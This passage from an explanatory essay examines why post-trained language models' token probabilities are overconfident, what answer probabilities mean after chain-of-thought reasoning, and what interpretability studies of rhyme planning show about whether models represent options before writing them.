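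The experiment used the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models, and ran each tuned version with and without its chat template. The questions came from MMLU, and confidence was the probability of the answer letter after "Answer:".

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain text | ECE, tuned, chat template | Accuracy, base to tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 62.8% to 69.1% |
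| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 74.0% to 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 67.7% to 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 81.4% to 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 49.5% to 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 73.0% to 74.5% |

Every tuned model was more accurate than its base version but worse calibrated. Tuning raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131 on average and the template added 0.027, so post-training accounts for more than four fifths of the total increase. The increases varied a lot between models. Llama 3.1 70B's error rose relatively little, while Gemma 3 4B's became about seven times as large.

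The tuned Gemma 3 4B's score of 0.42 is about as bad as possible for a model that is wrong 42% of the time, since a model that gave nearly 100% to every answer it chose would score about the same. (The paper says that it scores all four options, but such a model would then score only about 0.21, so the figures look like errors for the chosen answer alone.) A probability near 100% from this model therefore indicates little more than which letter it chose.

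Asking the models for their confidence didn't remove the gap between base and tuned versions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the models a proposed answer and tried three ways of asking whether it was correct: the probability of the word "true", a stated percentage, and a choice from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". With the chat template, all six tuned models had a higher ECE than their base versions on all three measures. For Gemma 3 4B, ECE based on the probability of "true" was 0.02 in the base version and 0.65 in the tuned version.

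Comparable figures for the leading commercial models don't seem to exist. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the developers' public reports for nine recent models and families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They call their review illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases. Outsiders can't easily produce the figures themselves, because companies rarely release the base model or, for many of the newest assistants, the token probabilities.

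### More confidence in an answer marked as the model's own

Kadavath and colleagues had noted that their models had no explicit way to distinguish text they had generated from text someone else had supplied. A chat template marks this difference, which allowed Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues to place the same answer in either the assistant's message or the user's and then ask for the model's confidence that it was correct.

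Confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's message. On MMLU, the average difference was 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for stated percentages and 27 for the seven phrases. The pattern was the same on GSM8K, on TruthfulQA and on a version of MMLU without listed options. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model tested, also showed it, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. That test compared two ways of asking the same assistant, so it doesn't measure what post-training did to GPT-5.2.

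Researchers asked about all four options for each question in turn. Only one option can be right, so the four confidence figures should add up to 100%. When the answers were in the user's message, the average total was between 135% and 243%, depending on the method. When they were in the assistant's message, it was between 198% and 315%.

In their interpretation, the model treats its own answer as one it must have been confident in, since otherwise it would have given a different one. However, the experimenters put every option in the assistant's message in the MMLU test, so most of the model's "own" answers were ones it would not have chosen. The effect must therefore come largely from the marker rather than from anything the network computed when choosing an answer. The prompts for stated percentages also used "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other, which might explain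 part of the gap.

Whichever interpretation is right, it helps to move an answer into the user's message before asking the model about it. This made the models better calibrated, sometimes as well calibrated as the base versions, without retraining. But it also shows that a confidence figure can change by 20 points because of a label that has no bearing on whether the answer is true.

### Why post-training makes models overconfident

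One proposed cause is a preference for confident wording. RLHF usually scores answers with a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on the same response with a high confidence score attached and with a low one. All of them favoured high confidence, though to different degrees. The paper also found that models trained with RLHF overstated their confidence on all five question sets tested. This resembles the tone example, except that a learned model replaces the raters.

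Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, instead blame preference collapse, in which training on preferences concentrates probability on the favoured answer and neglects alternatives that people also liked. The loss function of DPO shows how this can happen. In the form given by Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, the loss for one comparison is

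$$-\ln\sigma(\beta\ln\rho), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\rho$ is the factor by which training has raised the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B in 60% of comparisons, and the earlier model gave them equal probability. This is a cross-entropy loss, so it is lowest when $\sigma(\beta\ln\rho)$ equals 0.6, with $\rho$ measured in A's favour. That makes $\rho$ equal to $1.5^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 1, A ends up 1.5 times as probable as B, which matches the raters. With $\beta$ at 0.1, A ends up about 58 times as probable, or 98% to 2%.

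The loss then reproduces the raters' 60% exactly, but as the probability of preferring A, not of writing it. If the raters split 60–40 because they weren't sure which answer was right, the model's 98% for A doesn't reflect their doubt. If they all prefer A, the loss keeps falling as $\rho$ grows, so the optimum gives B no probability.

Xie and colleagues make a similar argument about RL. Each update raises the probability of answers that score even slightly above average, and many updates can bring that probability close to 1. Common RL methods limit how far each update can move the probabilities, but they don't limit the total movement over thousands of updates. This is the $\beta$ = 0 case of the tilting formula, which has no penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Such a penalty would stop the process sooner.

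Benchmark scoring may also contribute. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite Kalai and colleagues (2025), who point out that most benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, more than admitting ignorance does. If wrong answers lost a point, the same guess would average −0.4. Developers who train their models to do well on such benchmarks end up rewarding confident guesses.

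These causes can operate together, but each explains some observations better than others. Leng and colleagues measured models' stated confidence, and a bias toward confident wording can't directly explain the MMLU results, because the answers there are single letters. Preference collapse and repeated rewards for the best guess fit those results better. The scoring of "I don't know" mainly explains why a model answers when it should abstain. None of the MMLU comparisons isolates a cause, since the tuned models had been through several kinds of training. Nakkiran and colleagues' Mistral comparison suggests that preference training is responsible, but it tested only one model family.

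### One model, three kinds of further training

Xie and colleagues compared training methods more directly. They trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,600 steps on the same data, one with fine-tuning on example answers, one with GRPO (a common RL method) and one with DPO. The data covered seven sets of tasks, including trivia, school maths and sorting news stories by topic.

For tasks with a fixed list of labels, the confidence score was the probability of the chosen label, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the valid labels added up to 1. For maths and trivia, the experimenters asked the model whether its answer was correct, then divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The table gives averages over the seven sets.

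| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| RL (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Fine-tuning did far better than the other methods on both measures of confidence. The abstract also says that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but the results only partly support this. Both methods lowered the ECE, which means better calibration. The AUROC barely changed after GRPO and fell after DPO, mostly because it dropped from 0.773 to 0.629 on the maths problems.

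Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to better accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy if confidence stays the same. This explanation fits GRPO, where accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 0.028. With DPO, accuracy rose by 3.1 points but ECE fell by 0.046, so something else probably improved as well.

A more serious limit is that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through RL, so the experiment tests whether further training repairs a model with damaged calibration, not whether each method damages a calibrated one. The fine-tuning data also included the questions about whether an answer was correct, with the right replies, so cross-entropy loss trained the model on outcomes to learn how often to say "Yes". That repairs calibration effectively, but ordinary fine-tuning on helpful conversations might not work as well.

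### What survives the distortion

The probabilities of a post-trained model can still rank answers well when their calibration is poor. Bentegeac and colleagues provide good evidence for this. They gave nine post-trained models 2,522 questions from the United States medical licensing exam. They asked each model for a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and also recorded the probability of the letter.

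The token probabilities had an AUROC between 0.70 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 0.87 (GPT-4o). The models' stated confidence had a lower AUROC for every model, between 0.51 and 0.70. They usually stated a confidence of 90 or more whether they were right or wrong.

The token probabilities were also badly inflated. GPT-4's median probability rounded to 100%, and so did the cut-off that best separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Yet 94% of its answers above that cut-off were right, compared with 57% of those below it. For GPT-4o, the figures were 98% and 66%. Much of the information was evidently in differences that rounding hides, such as between 99.6% and 99.99%.

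Calibration was much more uneven. GPT-4o's error, measured with a variant of the ECE, was below 10 points, while Phi-3-Mini's was above 40. The ranking was also unreliable for the two smallest models on questions from mainland China, where their AUROC fell to 0.56 and 0.59. The study covers only single-letter answers from models that were current in mid-2024.

If the options are still in roughly the right order, rescaling can often correct their probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues used a temperature of 2.5, which divides the logits by 2.5, and found that this largely fixed their assistant's calibration on three evaluations. For a question with two options, it turns 99.9% into 94%, 99% into 86% and 90% into 71%. Because the same temperature worked on all three evaluations, the result suggests that RLHF had sharpened the probabilities by a similar amount in each. Kadavath and colleagues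 warned that more intensive RL might cause distortions that a temperature can't correct, and developers now use much more RL than they did in 2022.

Temperature can undo the change exactly only if training raised every probability to the same power. Rewarding one answer doesn't do this. Applying a temperature of 2.5 to the tilted probabilities of 0.92, 0.06 and 0.02 gives 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14. Canberra is close to its original 0.60, but Sydney is about 1.5 times as probable as Melbourne instead of three times.

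Fine-tuning can restore intermediate confidence scores. Xie and colleagues used a model's confidence scores to decide when it should look up documents before answering a trivia question. Before fine-tuning, raising the confidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1. After fine-tuning, more scores fell between these extremes, and the same change in threshold increased the share from 2% to 84%. With the threshold at 0.7, the fine-tuned model looked up 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from looking up all of them.

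Fine-tuning may be able to restore calibration without hurting performance only up to a point. Xiao and colleagues call the regime where this is possible calibratable, and they find that models enter a non-calibratable regime as developers fine-tune them further for performance. For models in the non-calibratable regime, they add a term to the training loss that keeps the expected calibration error (ECE) low.

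These repairs aim to make confidence match accuracy on questions with known answers, but they don't recover the earlier model's distribution. To work back from Sydney's 6% to its original 30%, someone would need to know the rewards and $\beta$, and assume that training had reached the optimum. Users of commercial models generally don't have that information. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, for example, names RLHF but gives no further details of the training method.

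## Answer probabilities after the model has written out its reasoning

Post-training also teaches many models to write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token's probability depends on all the text before it, and by the time such a model answers, most of that text is its own reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so A must be correct", the token "A" will get a probability near 100%, even if the reasoning is unsound.

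### What 99% measures at the last step

Suppose a user asks a model the same question 100 times at temperature 1. The model writes a new chain of reasoning each time, and 70 chains end in A and 30 in B. At the last step, each chain gives its own answer a probability of 0.99 and the other answer 0.01. To find the probability of A for the question as a whole, we have to average over the chains:

$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(A \mid x, r)$$

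Here $x$ is the question and $r$ is one chain of reasoning. The result is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. Both 99% and 70% describe the model correctly. The 99% in the log of a single run is the probability of the answer given the question and that run's reasoning, while the 70% found by counting answers over many runs is the probability given the question alone.

The 99% and the 70% need not equal the chance that the answer is right. If A is right, the model puts 99% on the right answer in 70 runs and 99% on a wrong answer in the other 30, so the final probability is the same whether a run is right or wrong. If C is right, all 100 runs are wrong. The 70% is no more reliable as an estimate of accuracy, because written reasoning breaks the calibration that base models show when they answer immediately.

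*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which GPT-3.5's likely answer changed partway through its reply. The question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the model wrote "Mia Sara", the name of an actress born on June 19, 1967. After that, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. Confidence was about 40% when estimated at the first token of the reply and about 100% when estimated at the last.

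Low entropy at the answer could just mean that each chain has settled on one. In the 100-chain example, the entropy at the last step is only 0.06 nats, while the entropy of the answers across runs is 0.61. This complicates a finding in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) that token probabilities have much lower entropy when the prompt asks for written reasoning. The paper concludes that reasoning reduces the model's uncertainty. It also found lower entropy for right answers than for wrong ones, so the final probabilities of real models do carry some information about accuracy.

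### When the answer settles

If the last token comes too late to show any doubt, we can look for the point where the answer was settled. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Their main task asks whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model must fill in a five-line template with two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and finally "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no".

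At every token before the verdict, they computed how probable the phrases that state each answer would be as the next piece of text. Their score is the log-odds of yes against no:

$$\delta_t = \ln P(\text{yes phrases} \mid \text{text so far}) - \ln P(\text{no phrases} \mid \text{text so far})$$

A score of 0 is an even split. A score of 2 means 88% for yes and 12% for no, after rescaling the two to add up to 100%. The answer's onset is the first token at which a simple program can read the answer from the text. The commitment time is the earliest token at which the score favours the eventual answer by at least 2 and then stays on that side until the onset. The lead is the number of tokens from the commitment time to the onset. If the commitment time is token 26 and the onset is token 43, the lead is 17.

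Letting the model continue from each point and checking its answer would not have worked, because the experiment always took the most probable token and every continuation would have reproduced the same reply.

The last column of the table comes from a replication with tighter control of the output format.

| Task | Runs | Mean onset (tokens) | Mean lead | Mean lead, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
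| Is the sum even? | 96 | 43.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Same task, different wording | 96 | 53.8 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Same task, "affirmative" or "negative" | 96 | 41.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Is one sum larger than another? | 64 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

In the parity results, these leads are weak evidence that the model privately chose an answer before its visible working had settled it. The written total already determines the verdict, but the program doesn't register it until the last line. The median lead in the three parity conditions was 9 or 10 tokens, roughly the length of the last two lines, so in many runs the score may have settled just when the written total did. The comparison task is better evidence for an early preference, because the score settled about five tokens into the reply, before the model could have written both sums.

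Scores from early in the reply were often misleading. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that predicted the final answer as soon as the score reached 2 in either direction and had kept the same sign for three positions. On the parity tasks, the rule fired almost immediately and matched the eventual answer in 51% or 52% of runs, which is about chance, even though the scores would imply at least 88% confidence if read that way. On the comparison task, it matched in 95% of runs. In the replication, rules tuned on other runs matched the eventual answer about 90% to 100% of the time, but they didn't fire until the reply was well under way.

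The rule probably failed partly because the score compares the probabilities of the two verdicts at the start of the reply, where both are very improbable because the model is about to write a partial sum. If the yes phrases have a probability of one in a million and the no phrases one in eight million, the score is about 2.1, but this is weak evidence of how the reply will end once the model has done the arithmetic. The 70% in the 100-chain example is different because it comes from counting complete replies.

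The score also settles on wrong answers. In the comparison task, 10 of the 64 runs gave the wrong answer, and in 8 of those the score had settled on that answer an average of 18.6 tokens before it appeared. The score predicts what the model will write, so an early, stable score is not a sign that the answer is true.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to steer the score by adding to the network's internal activity at one layer. Their strongest setting moved the score in the intended direction in 68% of cases, but the average shift was only 0.115, while the score was typically 2.58 away from an even split. The favoured answer switched in 1.6% of cases, and none of the written final answers changed. These results show that the intervention slightly affects the score, but they don't show that the researchers had found what controls the answer.

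They limit their claims because the tasks are simple, the main tests use one model, and the experiment doesn't cover random sampling. Smaller tests on three other models also found positive leads. The score depends on which phrases count as "yes" and "no", so they don't call it a belief. They also don't claim that the text written after the commitment time is only for show.

On some tasks, the answer is predictable before the model writes anything. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the answer Llama-3.1-8B would give after writing an explanation, using only its internal activity at the last token of the prompt. When a probe was confident, the system skipped the explanation and returned the predicted answer. Over 27 sets of classification tasks, this cut computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy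 by at most 1.4 points. The probes did worse when replies were longer, and they could not predict whether an answer would be right. For many questions of this kind, the answers reached by different chains of reasoning probably split more like 99 to 1 than 70 to 30.

### Tokens where the outcome can change

When the chains split 70 to 30, the split must arise somewhere in the text. At any point in a reply, the share of continuations that end in A is the average of the shares after each possible next token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Each invented example below has a next token split 70% to 30%, and 70% of its continuations overall end in A.

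| Next token (70% / 30%) | Share ending in A after each | Overall share |
|---|---|---|
| "Since" / "Because" | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.70 |
| "Let" / "First" | 0.79 / 0.49 | 0.70 |
| "multiply" / "add" | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.70 |

The choice between "multiply" and "add" completely determines the answer, while the choice between "Since" and "Because" has no effect on it. The token probabilities are identical in both cases, so we can't use them to tell the two cases apart. We have to force each token and see what answers the replies reach.

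Bigelow and colleagues measured how GPT-3.5's final answers depended on individual tokens in its replies, using 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They first generated one reply to each question using the most probable token at each step. Then, at every position, they took each alternative token whose probability was at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations from it and recorded the final answers. They used a statistical model to look for positions where the distribution of answers changed abruptly. They detected at least one in 63% of replies on a task about joining the last letters of names, 43% on MMLU, 27% on GSM8K, and none on simple coin-flip puzzles.

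Some of these forks are easy to understand. In one physics question, the reply had reached "a =", and the model gave "9" a 54% probability of being the next token and "8" a 29% probability. The formula it had just written evaluates to 8.9, the correct answer, but the model wrote 9.8. The 29% can almost be read as the probability of the answer 8.9, because "8" is its first digit.

Other forks seem unrelated to the answer. In a question about electricity use, the reply had reached "weekly consumption". If the next token was an opening parenthesis, the most likely final answer was $3,528, and if it was "by", the most likely answer was $504. Both are wrong, although the correct answer, 21, had been the most likely outcome at the start of the reply. The parenthesis affected the outcome more than most of the numbers around it, but it makes little sense to describe its probability as the model's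 confidence in a parenthesis.

Small chances of a fork can also add up over a long reply. If each of 150 tokens has a 1% chance of sending the reply somewhere very different, the reply has a 22% chance of avoiding all of them. Using this kind of calculation, Bigelow and colleagues estimated this chance at 13% to 33% on average, depending on the task. They described GPT-3.5's uncertainty as more chaotic than its confident final answers suggest.

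Newer work suggests that much of the apparently erratic variation between tokens came from small samples. With 30 continuations, an estimate of a true 70% share has a standard error of about 8 points, so estimates at neighbouring tokens can easily differ even when the true share is the same. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) used 200 continuations per alternative, and 1,000 for a few questions, on two models with 8 billion parameters. With these larger samples, the distribution of answers was mostly smooth, with sharp changes at a few forks. The remaining variation shrank with the number of samples at almost exactly the rate expected from random sampling. These results support the existence of forks, but not the idea that almost any token might change the answer. Both models answered multiple-choice questions with fairly short replies, so the pattern may differ in the much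 longer reasoning of current systems.

### High entropy without doubt about the answer

Resampling takes a lot of compute, so many researchers look for forks using only the entropy of the next-token distribution. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition maths problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, so the next token was practically certain, and 20% had an entropy above 0.672. If these figures are in nats, that threshold is about the entropy of a 60–40 split between two tokens, and a 70–30 split falls slightly below it.

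The tokens with the highest average entropy were words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose". Those with the lowest were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" and argue that they determine the direction of the reasoning. Raising the temperature only at these tokens improved the model's scores, while lowering it there made the scores worse.

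They also tested the idea by training models on maths problems with reinforcement learning. For an 8-billion-parameter model, updating on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy worked about as well as using all tokens. For a 32-billion-parameter model it worked better, scoring 56.7% on a 2025 competition, compared with 45.6% when using all tokens. Training on only the other 80% worked much worse.

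These are good reasons to think that high-entropy tokens matter for learning. They are weaker evidence that high entropy reflects doubt, because training can adjust very little at a token that already has a probability near 100%, whatever the alternatives mean. After training, about 87% of the high-entropy positions were also high-entropy for the base model. So most of this uncertainty was already present in the base model's predictions of text, where a new sentence can begin in many ways.

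Results from other studies differ on which words these are. *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) found mostly function words and connectives, including "the", "so", "but" and "perhaps", in two other reasoning models. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), the top 1% by entropy were mainly formatting symbols and terms such as "sqrt" and "times", while "Wait" and "Perhaps" appeared among the tokens with the lowest probability. The studies use different models and thresholds, and Wang and colleagues ranked words by their average entropy instead of ranking individual positions, which may explain some of the difference.

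High entropy can mark a choice of method, but most high-entropy tokens don't involve one. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified planning tokens by their function in the solution. Although more than half of them had high entropy, they made up fewer than 10% of all high-entropy tokens, most of which varied only in phrasing.

Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate the sources of entropy mathematically. They divide the vocabulary into connectives and formatting on one side and everything else, which they call content, on the other. If $s$ is the total probability of the connective side, the entropy at a position is

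$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H^{S} + (1-s)\,H^{C}$$

The first term is the uncertainty about whether a connective comes next, $H^S$ is the uncertainty about which connective, and $H^C$ is the uncertainty about which content token. Suppose a model is equally likely to write a connective or the number "12", and there are five equally likely connectives. The total entropy is 1.50 nats, but none of it is uncertainty about which number to write. At another position, the model is certain to write a number, with 70% on "12" and 30% on "7". The entropy there is only 0.61 nats, all of it uncertainty about the number. Ranking the two positions by entropy would therefore wrongly select the first as the one where the result is in doubt.

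Among the 20% of positions with the highest entropy, the connective side was mainly responsible for 26% to 41% in maths-trained and distilled models (models trained on a stronger model's reasoning). Content was mainly responsible for the rest, but "content" here covers every word outside a list of connectives and formatting symbols, so it includes many choices of phrasing. In one distilled model, knowing which connective the model wrote also gave more than one bit of information about the first content token after it. Some of that information is presumably grammatical, but a reply that continues with "But" may well differ in substance from one that continues with "So". All the models in this study had 3 billion parameters or fewer.

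*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) treats the frequent high-entropy words "wait", "check" and "hold" as signs of hesitation and self-correction. They may sometimes be, but a model can also write "wait", check its arithmetic, and reach the same answer in every run. Resampling from "wait" and from the token that would have replaced it, then comparing the answers, would test whether the word matters to the answer. Entropy alone can't show this. Similarly, Kim and No found that forcing very improbable first words barely changed the accuracy of post-trained models.

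### Reading a reasoning model's log

Suppose the agent that tidies project files now reasons in writing before it acts. Its log contains the sentence "The user may need these later, so I'll archive them", followed by the token "archive" at 99%. That probability depends on the reasoning already written, so it doesn't show that the risk of deletion was about 1%. If 30 of 100 runs would reason that the files were obsolete and then delete them, also at 99%, the risk on the next run is about 30%. A manager can estimate that risk by repeating the task from the original instructions in a test copy of the folder. Starting after the written reasoning would give "archive" almost every time, because the model would be continuing from text that had already chosen archiving.

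A low probability at the final step suggests that the working did not settle the answer. A token with 30% probability earlier in the log could be a real fork or a choice between two ways to start a sentence. Repeated runs from the beginning measure how often each outcome occurs, but they don't locate the fork. Locating it requires resampling from many points along the reply, which took Bigelow and colleagues about a million tokens per question. *Forking Fast* cut its own sampling to an eighth, with a small loss of accuracy, by resampling at fewer points and smoothing the results. When the resampling points were 32 or more tokens apart, it effectively missed the forks.

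## Whether a spread of probability shows that options were weighed

Repeating the folder task many times shows how often the agent deletes the files, but not whether it weighed deletion in the runs where it archived them. That depends on what the network computed before it produced the probabilities.

### What weighing requires

To weigh deleting against archiving, the network needs internal activity that represents each action and something about it, such as whether the user could still recover the files afterwards. It then has to compare these assessments, and the comparison has to affect what it writes. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, similarly describes deliberation as a process that may involve examining possible outcomes, evaluating them, and selecting an action by comparing them.

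The 30% on "delete" establishes none of this. Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, so if any positive probability were enough, the agent would have considered every token, including "giraffe". A 5% threshold would exclude "giraffe", but a table of word counts could still meet it, just as the table of weather records could give 30% for rain. If logs of similar tasks continued with "archive" 700 times and "delete" 300 times, the table would give the same percentages as the agent, although it contains nothing about what happens to the files.

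The network does more than look up counts. It computes its percentages by comparing the tokens' scores, and a defender of the deliberation inference could reply that this is already weighing. In a limited sense it is, but the scores only measure how well each token continues the text, and the network scores "giraffe" in the same way as "delete". The manager is worried that the agent assessed the act of deleting the files. To support that, we need evidence of activity that reflects the action and its consequences, as well as the word.

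An agent can evaluate an option without working through its consequences. Sion draws on a distinction from reinforcement learning, where some methods evaluate an action by predicting what will follow and others use a value stored from past experience. An agent with stored values of 0.9 for archiving and 0.4 for deleting would compare two evaluations without predicting anything about these particular files. Whether to call that weighing is partly a matter of definition, but the difference matters to the manager because an agent that relies on stored values may not take into account that this folder has no backup.

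A low probability doesn't show that an option wasn't weighed, either. An agent that considered deletion carefully and rejected it might give "delete" 0.01%, while an agent that just reproduced patterns in old logs might give it 30%.

### The draw happens outside the network

Suppose the sampler picks a random number between 0 and 1, and chooses "archive" if the number is below 0.7 and "delete" otherwise. The agent archives the files if the number is 0.65 and deletes them if it is 0.85, but the network does the same computation in both cases. Any weighing the network did went into the 70–30 split, and the random number determined which option was chosen. So if the agent archives the files, it would be misleading to say that it considered deletion and decided against it, even if it did consider deletion.

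The text that goes back into the network would be the same if "archive" had had a probability of 99%. Later steps can still use the network's internal activity at earlier positions, which may keep some trace of the uncertainty, but the text doesn't show that "delete" could easily have come up. If the manager asks why the agent archived the files, the reply continues a text in which it archived them. If the sampler had drawn "delete", asking why would probably have produced reasons for deleting them.

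In *Role Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) illustrate the point with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a model to think of an object and tries to guess it. When the user gives up, the model names an object that fits the answers it has given. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that also fits. A person who had picked an object at the start would name the same one every time.

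For example, the model may have said that the object is metal, smaller than a hand and common in offices. If regenerating the last reply produces a key 40% of the time, a coin 35% and a paper clip 25%, then "I was thinking of a key" doesn't report an earlier choice. Shanahan and colleagues describe the possible objects as a set that shrinks with each answer. This set describes which replies are still consistent with the text, but it doesn't show that the network had activity representing a key, a coin and a paper clip while it was answering the questions.

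Regenerating a response can show that a model had not settled on an object, but it can't easily show that the model had. If the model names a key every time, it may have settled on a key early, but the repetition may also occur because the user set the temperature to 0 or because the answers left only one obvious object.

### Candidate rhymes at the end of a line

The best evidence that a network can represent options it hasn't written comes from poems. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet that starts "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". One completion was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers separated the model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to become active for one recognizable thing, such as a particular word.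 Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

When Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "habit" much more often, and the words before it changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The "rabbit" features had been promoting a comparison with "like a", which fits "rabbit" better than "habit".

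They could also make the model use a word that the poem gave it no reason to use. They injected features for "rabbit" and "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One "rabbit" line that they list as a success ends in "hare", so the features may represent some of the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

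These results show that the network represented at least two candidate endings and that these representations affected what it wrote. They show less clearly whether the network evaluated and compared the endings. When "rabbit" was suppressed, the line ended with "habit" instead. We would expect this if the network had compared the two words and chosen "rabbit", but also if the mention of a carrot had activated "rabbit" more strongly and nothing in the network had assessed which word would make the better line.

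The poems also show that an option can be active inside the network while it is practically absent from the next-token distribution. A second line is very unlikely to begin with "rabbit", so "rabbit" should have almost no probability at the line break. A log of the five most probable tokens there might list "His", "And", "He", "But" and "The", and omit both of the words that the network was preparing to use. Such a list can therefore leave out options that were under consideration, and it may also include tokens that were scored but never considered.

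A word that a model plans to write later sometimes indirectly affects its next-token probabilities. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found features in Qwen-3 models that represent a planned word such as "accountant" and cause the model to write "an" instead of "a" before it. If "an" has a probability of 30%, part of that may come from a planned word, but the figure doesn't identify the word.

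### Repeating the test on open models

Claude's weights are not public, so other researchers have looked for the same behaviour in open models. Hanna and Ameisen say a model shows latent planning only if an internal representation causes it to write a specific later word or concept and also shapes the preceding words so that the later word or concept fits. They found that this ability grows with size in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When completing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

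In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured a model's average activity at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted it from the average for lines with another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's activity at a single token near the end of a new first line. In one Gemma 2 example, where the first line ended in "a bird's wing", this changed the second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

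To test whether the middle of the line leads up to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply that word again. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. The same kind of intervention also worked on questions, where steering a model toward a different noun changed how often it wrote "a" or "an" before the noun in all 23 models.

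Maar and colleagues treat this as evidence that the models represent a planned rhyme or answer in advance. The rhyme results have a simpler explanation. In most of the models, the intervention worked reliably only on the last word of the first line. Making the activity at "wing" resemble the activity at "light" may just change the sound that the second line has to match. The model could then work out a rhyme while writing the second line, without having represented any candidates at the end of the first.

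In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested this more directly in 14 models. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activity at the line break. The probes did well in the largest model of each family, so the activity there contained information about the rhyme in those models. They then ran each model on pairs of first lines with different rhymes and copied the activity at one position from one run into the other. The table shows how often the second line switched to the other rhyme when they copied the activity at every layer.

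| Model | Copied at the rhyme word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only model in which the line break mattered much. In the other 13, copying the activity there changed the rhyme at most 7% of the time. These models kept using the rhyme word itself as they wrote the second line. Ma and Rui conclude that a probe's success is not by itself evidence of planning, since a network can contain information at a position without using it there. Each figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples per pair, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is far too large to attribute to sampling.

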